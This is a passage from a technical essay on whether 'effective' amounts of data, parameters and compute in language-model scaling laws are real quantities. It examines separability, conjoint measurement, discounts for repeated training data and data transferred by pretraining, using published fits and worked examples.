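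A formula can therefore predict every loss to within 0.01 and still leave its exchange rates uncertain by a quarter, so two published rates that differ by that much may be consistent. For the remaining tests, it is usually better to convert a claim about effective amounts into a predicted loss and compare that with the observed loss, because this conversion doesn't magnify the error.

### Separability

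An effective unit merges several inputs into one. Effective parameters, for instance, combine the number of parameters with the bits used to store each, and the law then needs only the combined figure and the amount of data. Economists worked out when such a merger is legitimate while studying production and demand. Let f be a smooth function that rises with three inputs, x, y and z, such as the negative of the loss. It can be written as

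f(x, y, z) = F(g(x, y), z)

only if the ratio of the marginal effects of x and y does not depend on z. The marginal effect of x is the change in f per small increase in x, so the ratio is the rate at which one input can replace the other. The result goes back to Leontief (1947), in *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships*, and to a paper that Sono published in Japanese in 1945. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (2018), in *Separability*, give it in both directions: if the ratio is independent of z, a suitable g exists.

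If f has the merged form, the marginal effects of x and y both contain the factor ∂F/∂g. This factor cancels from their ratio, and since z enters only through it, the ratio doesn't depend on z. Conversely, the ratio determines the slope at each point of the curves of equal f on a chart of x against y. If the ratio is the same for every z, so are the curves, and g can be any function that numbers these curves in order.

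For repeated text, x could be the number of distinct tokens, y the number of passes and z the size of the model. A single figure for effective data exists only if extra passes can replace new text at the same rate in small models and large ones. Suppose that repetition instead adds a penalty to the loss of

0.2 × (R − 1) × N/U,

where R is the number of passes, N the parameters in billions and U the distinct tokens in billions. Four passes over 20 billion tokens then add 0.03 for a model with 1 billion parameters, and the text is worth 60 billion fresh tokens. For a model with 4 billion parameters the penalty is 0.12, and the same text read the same number of times is worth 29 billion. The coefficient here is invented, but Chai and Xiong fit a penalty of nearly this shape.

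If separability fails, someone could still publish a table of effective data by model size. Each entry would describe a text and a model together, so a realist would have to stop saying that the text contains a certain amount of learnable material, while someone compiling an index could simply state the model size. If separability holds, one number can replace two whatever the value of the third input, which matched-loss inversion does not guarantee. Someone with the definitional view can accept this regularity as a fact about loss, but has to admit that the merged amount is a convenient way of expressing it.

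Testing whether an effective unit is more than a definition requires a third input. If loss depends on only two inputs, they can always be combined into one amount, because the loss itself can serve as that amount. Effective compute, which combines operations with better algorithms, is therefore untested until someone varies another input, such as the supply of training data, and checks whether the same algorithmic improvement still replaces the same number of operations.

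### Trade-offs and conjoint measurement

Many effective units specify a rule for combining the two inputs, which separability alone does not. If a parameter stored in 8 bits counts as 0.8 of a full one, effective parameters are N × h, where h depends only on the number of bits. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey's 1964 theory of conjoint measurement shows how to test such a rule without fitting a curve.

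Conjoint measurement grew out of a dispute over whether psychologists could measure anything. Lengths and masses can be added physically, by laying rods end to end or putting weights in the same pan. In 1940 a majority of a British Association for the Advancement of Science committee reported that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible because sensations can't be added this way. Luce and Tukey showed that trade-offs between factors can take the place of physical addition. Someone who can only rank combinations of two factors, such as an amount of food and the delay before receiving it, may still be able to give each factor its own numerical scale so that adding the two scale values reproduces the ranking. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, which is the form N × h.

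Narens and Luce set out the conditions. One is independence: if 8 bits give a lower loss than 4 at one network size, they must do so at every size. A more demanding one, the Thomsen condition, concerns ties. Suppose a team finds that

- 1 billion parameters at 8 bits tie with 1.6 billion at 4 bits, and
- 1.6 billion parameters at 16 bits tie with 2 billion at 8 bits.

Then 1 billion parameters at 16 bits must tie in loss with 2 billion at 4 bits. If h is 1, 0.8 and 0.5 for 16, 8 and 4 bits, the products of parameter count and h agree in all three cases. If the third tie fails by more than the noise between runs, no choice of h will make the rule work. The test requires knowing only which networks have equal losses when trained on the same data, so it doesn't depend on the flawed Chinchilla constants.

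Additivity is a much stronger condition than separability, as Blackorby and colleagues note. If three inputs contribute separate terms to a sum, any two of them can be merged without regard to the third. One pair can be merged this way even when the three inputs aren't additive. With N × h in the Chinchilla formula, parameters and bits can be merged without regard to data, but data and parameters can't be merged without regard to bits.

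Passing this test would give realists something like the structure that underlies many physical quantities, obtained from comparisons alone. It would not settle the units, because rankings determine a multiplicative scale only up to an exponent. If N × h reproduces the ranking, so does its square. Narens and Luce point out that the same is true of density, and that physicists choose the exponent by convention so that mass equals density times volume. For effective parameters, the convention is that a full-precision parameter counts as one. A realist can therefore defend the trade-off as a fact about networks, but "0.8 of a parameter" is partly a choice of scale.

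### Constancy across scale

Ties can also show whether an exchange rate is constant. If 10 billion filtered tokens match 20 billion ordinary ones, and 30 billion match 60 billion, then 40 billion must match 80 billion. Narens and Luce call this kind of condition distribution. It links a scale built from trade-offs to ordinary addition, and it fails whenever the exchange rate changes as the amounts grow.

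For compute, the drift follows from the exponents. Let the reducible loss be aC^−α for the old algorithm and a′C^−α′ for the new one. To match the new algorithm at compute C, the old one needs an amount C_old such that

a × C_old^−α = a′ × C^−α′.

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the compute multiplier:

multiplier = (a/a′)^(1/α) × C^(α′/α − 1).

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is (a/a′)^(1/α) at every scale. With α = 0.05, the ratio is raised to the twentieth power, so even a coefficient ratio of 1.05 is worth 2.65 times the compute. If the exponents differ, the multiplier changes with scale. With α = 0.05 and α′ = 0.055, it grows as C^0.1, so it doubles when compute rises a thousandfold. With the exponents that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fits to two kinds of network, 0.067 and 0.093, the multiplier would grow about fifteenfold over the same range.

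The difference is hard to detect in small runs. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.055, the ratio of the two reducible losses changes by only 2.3% over a hundredfold range of compute, although the multiplier rises by 58%. A team that sees no difference between the slopes may have data that are too noisy to show one, or may have assumed the wrong value for E, since subtracting a different E changes both slopes. If the new algorithm also lowers E, the multiplier grows without limit as the new losses approach the old E, and it is undefined below that value.

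A constant multiplier would let a lab measure an improvement in small runs and rely on the figure for its largest one. A realist would expect the multiplier to be constant if an algorithm had a fixed efficiency. But saying that the multiplier is constant is the same as saying that the scaling exponents agree, so someone with the definitional view can accept the forecast without accepting a new quantity. A multiplier that changes with scale counts against the realist view.

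### Composition

Corrections that researchers fitted apart should predict the loss when both apply. Suppose one team studies repetition at full precision and finds that 40 billion tokens from a certain repeated text count as 30 billion fresh ones. Another team studies precision on fresh text and finds that 1 billion low-precision parameters count as 0.7 billion. For a network with both handicaps, the formula gives

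1.69 + 406.4/(0.7 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(30 billion)^0.28 = 2.568.

Neither team used such a run, so the prediction could easily be wrong. If the observed loss were 2.600 and the parameter discount still held, the repeated text would be equivalent to about 24 billion fresh tokens instead of 30 billion. Repeated text would then be less useful at low precision, and each discount would have to be quoted with both the precision and the amount of repetition.

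Separability makes the forecast reasonable. If parameters and bits combine into effective parameters in the same way whatever the data, and distinct tokens and passes combine into effective data in the same way whatever the network, then the loss depends only on those two quantities, and researchers can study each combination separately. Success would be good evidence for the realist view, because two quantities estimated in separate experiments would have carried over to a third experiment. Someone with the definitional view has no reason to expect that. On the index view, a failure is an inconvenience that researchers can fix by publishing a joint figure.

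If one algorithmic change is worth 2× compute and another 3×, the two together are worth 6× only if neither affects the other's gain. Otherwise, the product can be too high or too low. Suppose two changes fix the same problem, so that either alone gives 2× and both together still give 2×. Multiplying the gains from adding each one separately to the old system predicts 4×, while multiplying the losses from removing each one separately from the finished system predicts no gain. If the changes instead do nothing alone but give 4× together, the first method predicts no gain and the second predicts 16×. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, multiplying individual estimates predicted a gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. A list of multipliers therefore needs to include what was already in the system when each was measured.

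### Agreement between yardsticks

In the opening example, 20 billion filtered tokens matched 40 billion ordinary ones on one test text. If the filter really doubled the data, the two models should also tie on other texts and on benchmarks. Suppose instead that on computer code the filtered model matches one trained on 25 billion ordinary tokens, and on encyclopaedia articles it matches one trained on 60 billion. Each filtered token then replaces 1.25 ordinary tokens on code, 2 on the original test text and 3 on encyclopaedia articles, and anyone who wants a single figure must decide how much weight to give each kind of text.

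Plotting models' scores on one yardstick against their scores on another tests whether the two agree, without calculating any exchange rates. If both scores depend on training only through the same effective amount, each is a function of the other, so every model should fall on the same curve, whatever its algorithm, data or number format. If some models sit off the curve by more than noise, one amount isn't enough to determine both scores.

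Agreement between models' scores on two samples of web text is weak evidence for a single underlying quantity, because the samples measure almost the same thing. If the newer models in a collection are also larger and better trained, all the scores rise together, and one number will seem to describe each model. Models that reached the same loss by different routes, such as a small network trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly, are more informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits one capability number per model to scores on 38 benchmarks, and some of the prediction errors look systematic. For instance, Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that includes images.

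If very different yardsticks give similar values for an effective unit, that would support the realist view more than a good fit on one yardstick would. If the values differ, that favours the index view, because choosing yardsticks means choosing weights. The definitional view is compatible with either result, since each yardstick defines its own effective unit.

### Independent measurement

Narens and Luce describe two ways to measure mass. An experimenter can compare containers of different volumes filled with different liquids, and build scales for volume and substance from the trade-offs between them alone. The experimenter can also put several objects in one pan and add their masses directly. The two scales for mass agree, up to the choice of exponent. Effective data has a counterpart to the first method, but it lacks a second one that never uses the loss it is supposed to explain.

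Suppose a team claims that effective data is proportional to a text's size after compression, on the theory that whatever a compression program can remove is predictable and a model learns little from it. If a sample of ordinary web text compresses to 30% of its original size and the filtered text to 42%, the predicted exchange rate is 42/30 = 1.4. The team can calculate this before training any model on the filtered text.

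The team then observes the loss of 2.486 from the opening example. That loss implies an exchange rate of 2 under the published constants, which makes the theory look wrong, but 1.4 under the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, which makes it look right. To keep the verdict from depending on the choice of constants, the team should train the reference model on 28 billion ordinary tokens (1.4 times 20 billion) and check whether the two losses match.

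A proposal of this kind may use one fitted constant to convert compressed size into tokens, provided that the constant is the same for every text. If each text has its own constant, the proposal becomes circular again. The team should also choose the compression program in advance, because a team that can try enough programs will find one that matches any exchange rate.

If such a measure kept predicting exchange rates for new texts and new network sizes, the definitional view would be hard to maintain, because someone could work out the effective amount without knowing the scaling law. Failure would be much weaker evidence against the quantity's existence, since compressed size may be the wrong thing to measure. But if compression, pattern counts and several other measures all failed, a realist's only evidence for the quantity would be the loss it was calculated from.

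## Repeated data as a fraction of fresh data

Repeated text is the easiest effective unit to test, because only the number of passes changes and researchers can train the same model on fresh text for comparison. They have trained more than a thousand models this way. The results agree fairly well about the first few passes but agree on little about later passes.

### The exponential discount

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a public collection of web text. They always repeated a subset as a whole and reshuffled it after each pass. In some experiments they fixed the amount of distinct text and varied the model size and the number of passes. In others they fixed the compute and replaced more and more of the fresh text with repeated text.

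Their formula assumes that each pass over a text is worth a constant fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. Let U be the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes after the first, so that four passes mean R = 3. The effective data is then

D′ = U × (1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^R).

When δ is small, this sum is close to

D′ = U × (1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))),

where R\* = (1 − δ)/δ. The team put D′ in place of D in the Chinchilla law and fitted R\* = 15.4. A large R\* means that repeated text keeps its value for longer. After R\* repetitions, a further pass is worth about 37% of a fresh one.

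Take 100 billion distinct tokens. Four passes process 400 billion tokens and give

D′ = 100 × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4))) ≈ 373 billion,

so each of the 300 billion repeated tokens counts as 0.91 of a fresh one. Sixteen passes process 1.6 trillion tokens and count as 1.06 trillion, or 0.64 per repeated token, and the last of those passes adds only 39 billion. However long training continues, D′ stays below U × (1 + R\*), which is 1.64 trillion here.

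Parameters get the same treatment, on the theory that a network far too large for its text wastes some of its capacity. If U_N is the best model size for one pass over the distinct text, and R_N = N/U_N − 1 measures the excess, then

N′ = U_N × (1 + R_N\*(1 − e^(−R_N/R_N\*))).

The fitted R_N\* is 5.3, and U_N is about 0.051 parameters per distinct token. For 100 billion distinct tokens, U_N is 5.1 billion. A network of 20.4 billion parameters then has 16.8 billion effective parameters, and no network has more than about 32 billion. Effective parameters therefore depend on the amount of distinct text, so the two corrections are not fully separate.

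In the best-known result, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. For the same run, the published law predicts a loss about 0.7% higher. Of that increase, 0.5 percentage points come from counting the 8.7 billion parameters as 7.3 billion, and only 0.2 points come from the discount on repeated tokens. Under the law, then, most of the small increase comes from an oversized network, although people usually cite the result as a fact about the value of repeated tokens.

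### How firmly the runs fix the discount

The same 182 runs are compatible with very different discounts on repeated tokens. When Muennighoff and colleagues discounted only the data and not the parameters, R\* was 2.9, which puts the ceiling for 100 billion distinct tokens at 392 billion. They also fitted the geometric series itself instead of the exponential approximation. That fit has a harsher discount on parameters and a δ of only 0.0104 for data, which puts the ceiling at about 9.6 trillion. The geometric fit explains the most variance, 81%, compared with 78% for the published fit, whose ceiling is 1.64 trillion, and 74% for the data-only fit.

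The reference curve is a further problem. Muennighoff and colleagues took its constants from data points that Hoffmann and colleagues had published for C4. Lovelace and colleagues checked those constants against the 29 runs in the later study that made a single pass, where no discount on repeated data applies, and found that they explained only 71% of the variance. Refitting the Chinchilla law to those runs raised the figure to 99%. With the refitted curve, R_N\* rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which in effect removes the discount on parameters and shows that most of the apparent waste of parameters came from an error in the reference curve.

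The refit also reversed the practical advice for when distinct text is scarce, from smaller models and more passes to larger models and fewer passes. The original advice had passed a test with 25 billion distinct tokens, in which Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model of the size that was optimal under their law. It was 27% smaller than the model that was optimal under the Chinchilla law, and it reached a lower loss.

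That success doesn't require any discount. Under the original constants, the ordinary Chinchilla law puts the best size for that compute budget at about 8.9 billion parameters, so the winning model had roughly 6.5 billion. Under the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the C4 runs, the ordinary law puts the best size at 5.5 billion. A better reference curve with no term for repetition would have favoured the smaller of the two models.

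### When another pass does harm

D′ never falls as R rises, so the formula implies that an extra pass can't make a model worse. Some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models did get worse. Before fitting the formula, they removed the cases they could identify, because it couldn't represent them. They expected suitable regularisation (methods that limit how much of its training text a network memorises) to prevent the problem. They also reported that the law badly underestimates the loss of failing models, such as those trained for 44 passes.

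Lovelace and colleagues trained models on a grid that includes these cases, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens and up to 16 passes. They fitted the Chinchilla law to 60 single-pass runs, fixed its constants, and compared ways of predicting the loss of 81 runs with repeated data. The exponential discount explained 58% of the variance. It predicted too low a loss under heavy repetition, and this error grew with the number of passes and with the size of the model relative to its text.

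Their replacement adds a penalty for overfitting, the tendency of a network to learn its training text at the expense of other text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

The data term counts repeated tokens in full, and the last term adds a separate penalty for them. This law also has a single new constant, P, which came out at 0.023. The law explained 95% of the variance, and a version with four constants explained 99%. On the older C4 runs, which the team hadn't used while developing the law, the one-constant penalty explained 94% of the variance among runs with repeated data, compared with 84% for the exponential discount.

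Lovelace and colleagues then trained models with the size and number of passes that each law predicts to be best for a given budget. The table gives the models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Distinct tokens and compute | Chinchilla law | Discounts on tokens and parameters | Additive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 | 280M parameters, 12 passes: 25.31 | 500M, 7 passes: 23.91 | 700M, 5 passes: 22.90 |
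| 500 million, 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 passes: 18.95 | 550M, 6 passes: 18.65 | 700M, 5 passes: 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 passes: 20.44 | 950M, 7 passes: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 passes: 17.73 |

Three settings are not many, but these are new runs, and the penalty law did better in all three. The last two rows also show that assuming repetition can't hurt can lead to a worse model. Someone who followed the discount law and doubled the compute on the same 500 million tokens would have got 19.34 instead of 18.65.

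### No single amount for every model size

The additive penalty rules out an effective amount of data that depends only on the text and the number of passes. Such an amount requires separability: extra passes must replace distinct tokens at the same rate in every network. Write T for β times the data term, βB/(U(1 + R))^β. Differentiating the law gives the reduction in loss

- from slightly more repetition: T/(1 + R) − PN/U, per pass;
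- from slightly more distinct text: (T + PRN/U)/U, per token.

The ratio of these two would have to be independent of N, but it falls as N grows, because a larger N lowers the first and raises the second. With 200 million distinct tokens and eight passes, the ratio changes sign at about 270 million parameters. More repetition lowers the loss of smaller networks and raises the loss of larger ones, while more distinct text helps both. No rule for combining U and R into one number can therefore fit both.

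Converting the predicted losses into fresh tokens shows how large the disagreement gets. Eight passes over 200 million tokens process 1.6 billion. Using the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted, this is worth

- 1.37 billion fresh tokens to a network with 50 million parameters,
- 0.79 billion to one with 250 million, and
- 0.46 billion to one with 500 million.

The more accurate four-constant version gives 1.50, 0.98 and 0.54 billion, so the simple form of the penalty doesn't cause the threefold spread.

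The spread shrinks when the penalty is small compared with the data term, as it is with few passes and plenty of text per parameter. In that case, a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a fresh one and hardly needs a discount. When the discount is large enough to matter, the effective amount of data depends on the network as well as the text.

### Measured curves against a fitted law

One way to keep effective data is to let the discount vary with the network. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, did this for models with 14 to 600 million parameters. They kept the exponential form but made R\* a function of the model size and of the distinct tokens per parameter:

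R\* = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41.

At 20 distinct tokens per parameter, their constants give an R\* of about 14 for a network with 30 million parameters and 4 for one with 600 million. Both exponents are negative, so repetition loses value as networks grow and as the number of distinct tokens per parameter increases.

Chai and Xiong found the opposite effect of plentiful text. Their fresh-token equivalence is the average value of a repeated token,

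η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U),

where D counts all the tokens processed and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss in one pass. A value of 1 means that repeats were as good as fresh text, 0 means that they were worthless, and a negative value means that they did harm. They read U_eq off a measured curve for each model size.

The grid covered five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters, training budgets of 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and up to 16 passes. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens at every budget. With eight passes, η was zero or below at 5 tokens per parameter but about 0.65 at 300. η fell to one half at four to five passes for budgets up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes for 300. At a given budget per parameter, this number of passes hardly changed with model size. That is compatible with the threefold spread above,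 because that example fixes the amount of text, which gives a larger model less text per parameter.

Part of the conflict probably comes from how Qin and colleagues estimate η. They first fit a law to single-pass runs, then find the η that makes the law reproduce each repeated run. They note that any error in the first fit goes into η and can push it above 1. Their single-pass fit has a typical error of about 4% of the loss. For a network with 150 million parameters trained on 30 billion fresh tokens, their constants predict a loss of 2.81 nats. A 4% error there could make the 30 billion tokens look like anything from 18 to 60 billion. The errors may be smaller in that part of their grid, but Chai and Xiong lost the rising trend in their own runs when they inverted a fitted law.

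The measured curves are more reliable, but they don't resolve the conflict, because the two teams also trained differently. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks a network's parameters towards zero during training, while Chai and Xiong used none. Applying both methods to both sets of models would show how much of the conflict each difference explains.

Neither method can give a valid discount to runs that ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Chai and Xiong found 21 such runs among the 80 they could check, with losses up to 3.21 bits per byte above the single-pass loss. Nearly all of them had made eight or sixteen passes over very little text per parameter.

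Fitting a discount formula to such runs anyway distorts the reference curve. On the full grid, the best effective-data law had a typical error of 13%, compared with 3% for a law with an additive penalty. The fit raised the data exponent β to 1.04 to match the steep rise in loss under heavy repetition, although the single-pass runs alone gave 0.19. It then predicted 1.79 bits per byte for a run on fresh text that scored 1.28. Evidently, an error in either the discount or the reference curve can mask an error in the other.

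The two studies that directly measure how much repetition raises loss agree better. Chai and Xiong compared each repeated run with a run on the same number of fresh tokens and found that the extra loss grows as (R × N/U)^1.07, where R again counts the passes after the first. Lovelace and colleagues found nearly the same penalty with different text, a different optimiser and a different approach to regularisation. The match is only approximate, since another set of runs by Chai and Xiong gave an exponent of 0.88 and a further dependence on model size. Still, two teams arriving at nearly the same formula is better evidence of a regularity than either fit alone, and the formula describes added loss without using effective tokens.

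### Same counts, different value

The formula for D′ does not account for the order of the training text. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens, the same number of times, in different orders. Going through the whole text and then starting again gave the best results, and shuffling the sections within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Repeating each section several times in a row before moving on raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Two runs with the same U, R and N can therefore have very different losses, but the formula gives them the same D′, which can match at most one of them.

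The way a model is trained matters at least as much. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their grid with weight decay ten times the standard strength, and P fell by roughly 70%, from 0.0231 to 0.0071. At thirty times the standard strength, P fell by a factor of 29. Switching to a more heavily filtered collection of text changed P by only 5%. Strong weight decay does, however, raise the loss when text is plentiful.

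Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the learning task in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. An ordinary, or autoregressive, language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model predicts randomly hidden tokens from the rest of the passage. The team trained 100 models of each kind, with the same basic architecture, on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. The exponential formula gave an R\* of about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. In extrapolations of the fitted laws, repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for about 4 passes with autoregressive models and about 100 with diffusion models.

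On 100 million distinct tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. But at the size and budget that are best for a single pass, diffusion models had a much higher loss than autoregressive models, 10.65 against 7.07.

The likely reason is that a diffusion model gets different prediction problems from the same passage every time. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this by training autoregressive models to predict tokens in several orders instead of only left to right. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 passes came close to that of diffusion models. Chai and Xiong instead split the same text into different tokens on each pass, which lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 passes but raised it at four or fewer. Repeated text seems to lose value because the model gets the same prediction problems again,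 and a training method can vary those problems without adding text.

Sparse training, which keeps a share of a network's parameters at zero and changes which ones as training proceeds, has a milder effect. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fitted an R\* of 4.4 for ordinary dense networks and about 6.9 for networks with half the parameters at zero. The comparison holds the number of non-zero parameters fixed, so the sparse network has twice as many parameters in total.

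The following table shows the effective data, in billions of tokens, that the formula gives for 100 billion distinct tokens at each published value of R\*. Most of the fits come from far smaller texts, so the table illustrates the formula and isn't a forecast.

| Fit | R\* | 4 passes | 16 passes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, dense | 4.4 | 317 | 525 | 540 |
| Wu and colleagues, half the parameters at zero | 6.9 | 343 | 712 | 790 |
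| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 349 | 763 | 875 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 370 | 1,020 | 1,497 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, published | 15.4 | 373 | 1,058 | 1,639 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, refit of the C4 runs | 23.8 | 382 | 1,213 | 2,482 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, autoregressive | 31.2 | 386 | 1,291 | 3,219 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, diffusion | 494 | 399 | 1,577 | 49,489 |

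A realist could accept that the value of repetition depends on both the text and the learner, much as the solubility of salt depends on the liquid. The diffusion result fits this view well. The rows for ordinary dense autoregressive models are harder to reconcile with it, because they range from 4.4 to 31.2 even though the learners are broadly similar and several teams used C4.

### Where the discount works

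At four passes, the rows of the table differ by about a quarter, but the ceilings differ by a factor of about 90. Someone who plans to train on a text three or four times can use almost any of these fits.

Direct measurements support this. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model on five kinds of text and found that a second pass improved it 98% to 101% as much as the same amount of fresh text. Their formula predicts that four passes, at about 20 training tokens per parameter, raise loss by roughly 0.01 bits per byte compared with fresh text, which is consistent with the small difference Muennighoff and colleagues saw in a far larger model. The useful range also widens when training suppresses overfitting. Under strong weight decay, the exponential discount explained 95% of the variance among the repeated runs of Lovelace and colleagues, compared with 58% under the standard setting.

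However, a law's accuracy over a few passes is weak evidence for its particular discount on repeated data. Under the constants of Muennighoff and colleagues, counting 400 billion processed tokens as 373 billion changes the predicted loss by only 0.003 nats, so a law that treated every repeat as fresh would do almost as well. Chai and Xiong likewise found that choosing the model size and number of passes as if repeats were fresh raised the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte, up to the point where more compute stops helping.

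A more demanding test comes from runs that repeat only part of their text. Chai and Xiong trained one group of models with half of the training tokens from passages seen twice, and another with a third from passages seen four times. Both groups had the same number of distinct tokens and of repeats. The exponential discount implies that concentrating the repeats on fewer passages is slightly worse. With an R\* of 4.5, which Chai and Xiong had fitted to runs that repeated whole texts, the predicted difference was 0.0046 bits per byte and the observed one was 0.0039, so the exponential form held for a kind of run that the fit had not included. With the published R\* of 15.4, the predicted difference is only 0.0016, less than half of the observed one.

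## Pretraining counted as extra data

A repeated token comes from the same text as the fresh token it stands in for, but researchers who count pretraining as extra data convert an amount of one kind of text, such as English, into an equivalent amount of another, such as Python. The conversion rate then depends on much more than the two kinds of text.

### From English to Python

Hernandez and colleagues trained language models on up to 22 billion characters of Python code. One group of models started from scratch, a second had first trained on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, and a third had first trained on half such text and half code in other programming languages. Model size and the amount of Python each varied by a factor of about 10,000, and they trained every model until its loss on held-out Python stopped improving.

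The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. Let D_F be the Python used in fine-tuning, the later training on the target subject, with both amounts in characters. For models pretrained on text alone, the team found

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38.

The fit holds only when Python data is scarce. The team defined scarce as at most a tenth of the data a model of that size needs to get within 1% of its best possible loss.

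For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters, 475 times the fine-tuning data. The team read a ratio of about 1,000 directly off the loss curves for the same case, so even here the fitted law and the measured curve differ by about a factor of two. With code in the pretraining mix, the multiplier becomes 210,000, the exponent on the fine-tuning data becomes 0.096, and the exponent on N stays at 0.38. The formula then gives about 545 million characters for the same model and fine-tuning data.

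### Not a stock carried by the corpus

The Python equivalent of the 24 billion characters of text depends on the model's size and how much Python it has to train on. By the formula, the text is equivalent to 142 million characters of Python for the original model, 342 million for a model ten times larger, and 215 million for the original model if it has ten times as much Python. The amount of pretraining text doesn't appear in the formula because the team never varied it, as *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out.

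The formula also gives D_T = 0 for a model that has seen no Python in fine-tuning, although pretrained models can already predict some Python. To estimate D_T in this case for a model the size of GPT-3, Hernandez and colleagues entered one character of fine-tuning data and got 370 million characters. Entering 300 characters instead, which is a few lines of code, multiplies the result by 2.8, an increase of more than 600 million characters. They called the extrapolation speculative, and it does apply the formula to a far larger model and a far smaller dataset than those they tested.

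One of their side experiments shows why the amounts don't simply add up. Before fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their pretraining text. To test whether the text simply contained that much stray Python, the team mixed in another 0.3%. If it had, the effective amount should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. Each added character of Python had the same effect as about 3.5 characters in a model trained on Python alone.

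The training schedule also affects the amount of effective data. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, of which 4 million were target data (mathematics, code or instruction-following examples). They used a measured reference curve to convert each loss into an equivalent amount of target data. Mixing general web text into the fine-tuning stage multiplied the effective target data by 1.09 to 1.87, with the smallest gain for code. Treating pretraining and fine-tuning as one continuous run, with a single schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), multiplied it by 9.9 for code, 6.4 for mathematics and 2.8 for instructions. In one comparison for mathematics, lowering the learning rate only over the last tenth of training, instead of throughout, multiplied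 it by 28. The target data and model size were the same in all of these comparisons.

### Negative equivalents

Pretraining sometimes made models worse when there was plenty of Python to train on. Hernandez and colleagues found that models with 1 million parameters reached a lower loss from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. If a pretrained model fine-tuned on 1 billion characters only matches one trained from scratch on 600 million, D_T is −400 million. The small pretrained models never matched those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size could make good use of. The team called this ossification because they thought pretraining had set the parameters in a way that later training couldn't undo. Their power law can't describe such cases, since it always gives a positive D_T.

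Ossification also occurs in larger networks. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared 2-billion-parameter models for a single language that were either fine-tuned from a multilingual model or trained from scratch. The fine-tuned model led at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The value of pretraining is zero at that point and negative afterwards. The compute needed to reach the crossover grew as N^1.65. Since C ≈ 6ND, doubling the model's size therefore increases the tokens needed to reach the crossover by about 57%.

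Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, varied the quantity that the 2021 study had held fixed. In more than 450 runs, they pretrained models on different amounts of web text, D₁, and then either enlarged them or trained them further on D₂ tokens of code or mathematics. The best-fitting law was

L = E + A × D₁^−a × D₂^−(b − c × log D₁).

More pretraining lowers the loss at the start of the second stage but makes it fall more slowly from there. On runs left out of the fit, this law had an error of 1.6 thousandths for code and 1.7 thousandths for mathematics. A law with a separate term for each stage had errors of 3.9 and 7.4 thousandths.

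The form proposed in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* came in between, at 2.2 and 3.3. In that form, extra pretraining multiplies the target data by the same factor regardless of how much target data there is, whereas in Liew and Kato's law the factor shrinks as D₂ grows. Their formula can be rearranged so that the whole effect of pretraining is in the term D₁^−(a − c × log D₂). Under their law, extra pretraining therefore stops helping when log D₂ reaches a/c and does harm beyond that point. Liew and Kato looked for this reversal in enlarged models, with up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the results varied too much between runs to show whether it happens.

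Hernandez and colleagues had warned that better tuning might prevent ossification, and the large effects of scheduling that Kotha and Liang found make this plausible. But poor tuning is probably not the whole explanation. Liew and Kato also started the second stage from models whose learning rate had not yet been lowered, which avoids one known problem. Even then, extra pretraining slowed later learning.

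### Whether the power law is a discovery

Someone with the definitional view can derive the 2021 formula from two ordinary loss curves. Suppose that when Python is scarce, a model trained from scratch has a reducible loss of u × D^−p whatever its size, and a pretrained model has v × N^−r × D_F^−q. Setting the two equal and solving for D gives

D = (u/v)^(1/p) × N^(r/p) × D_F^(q/p).

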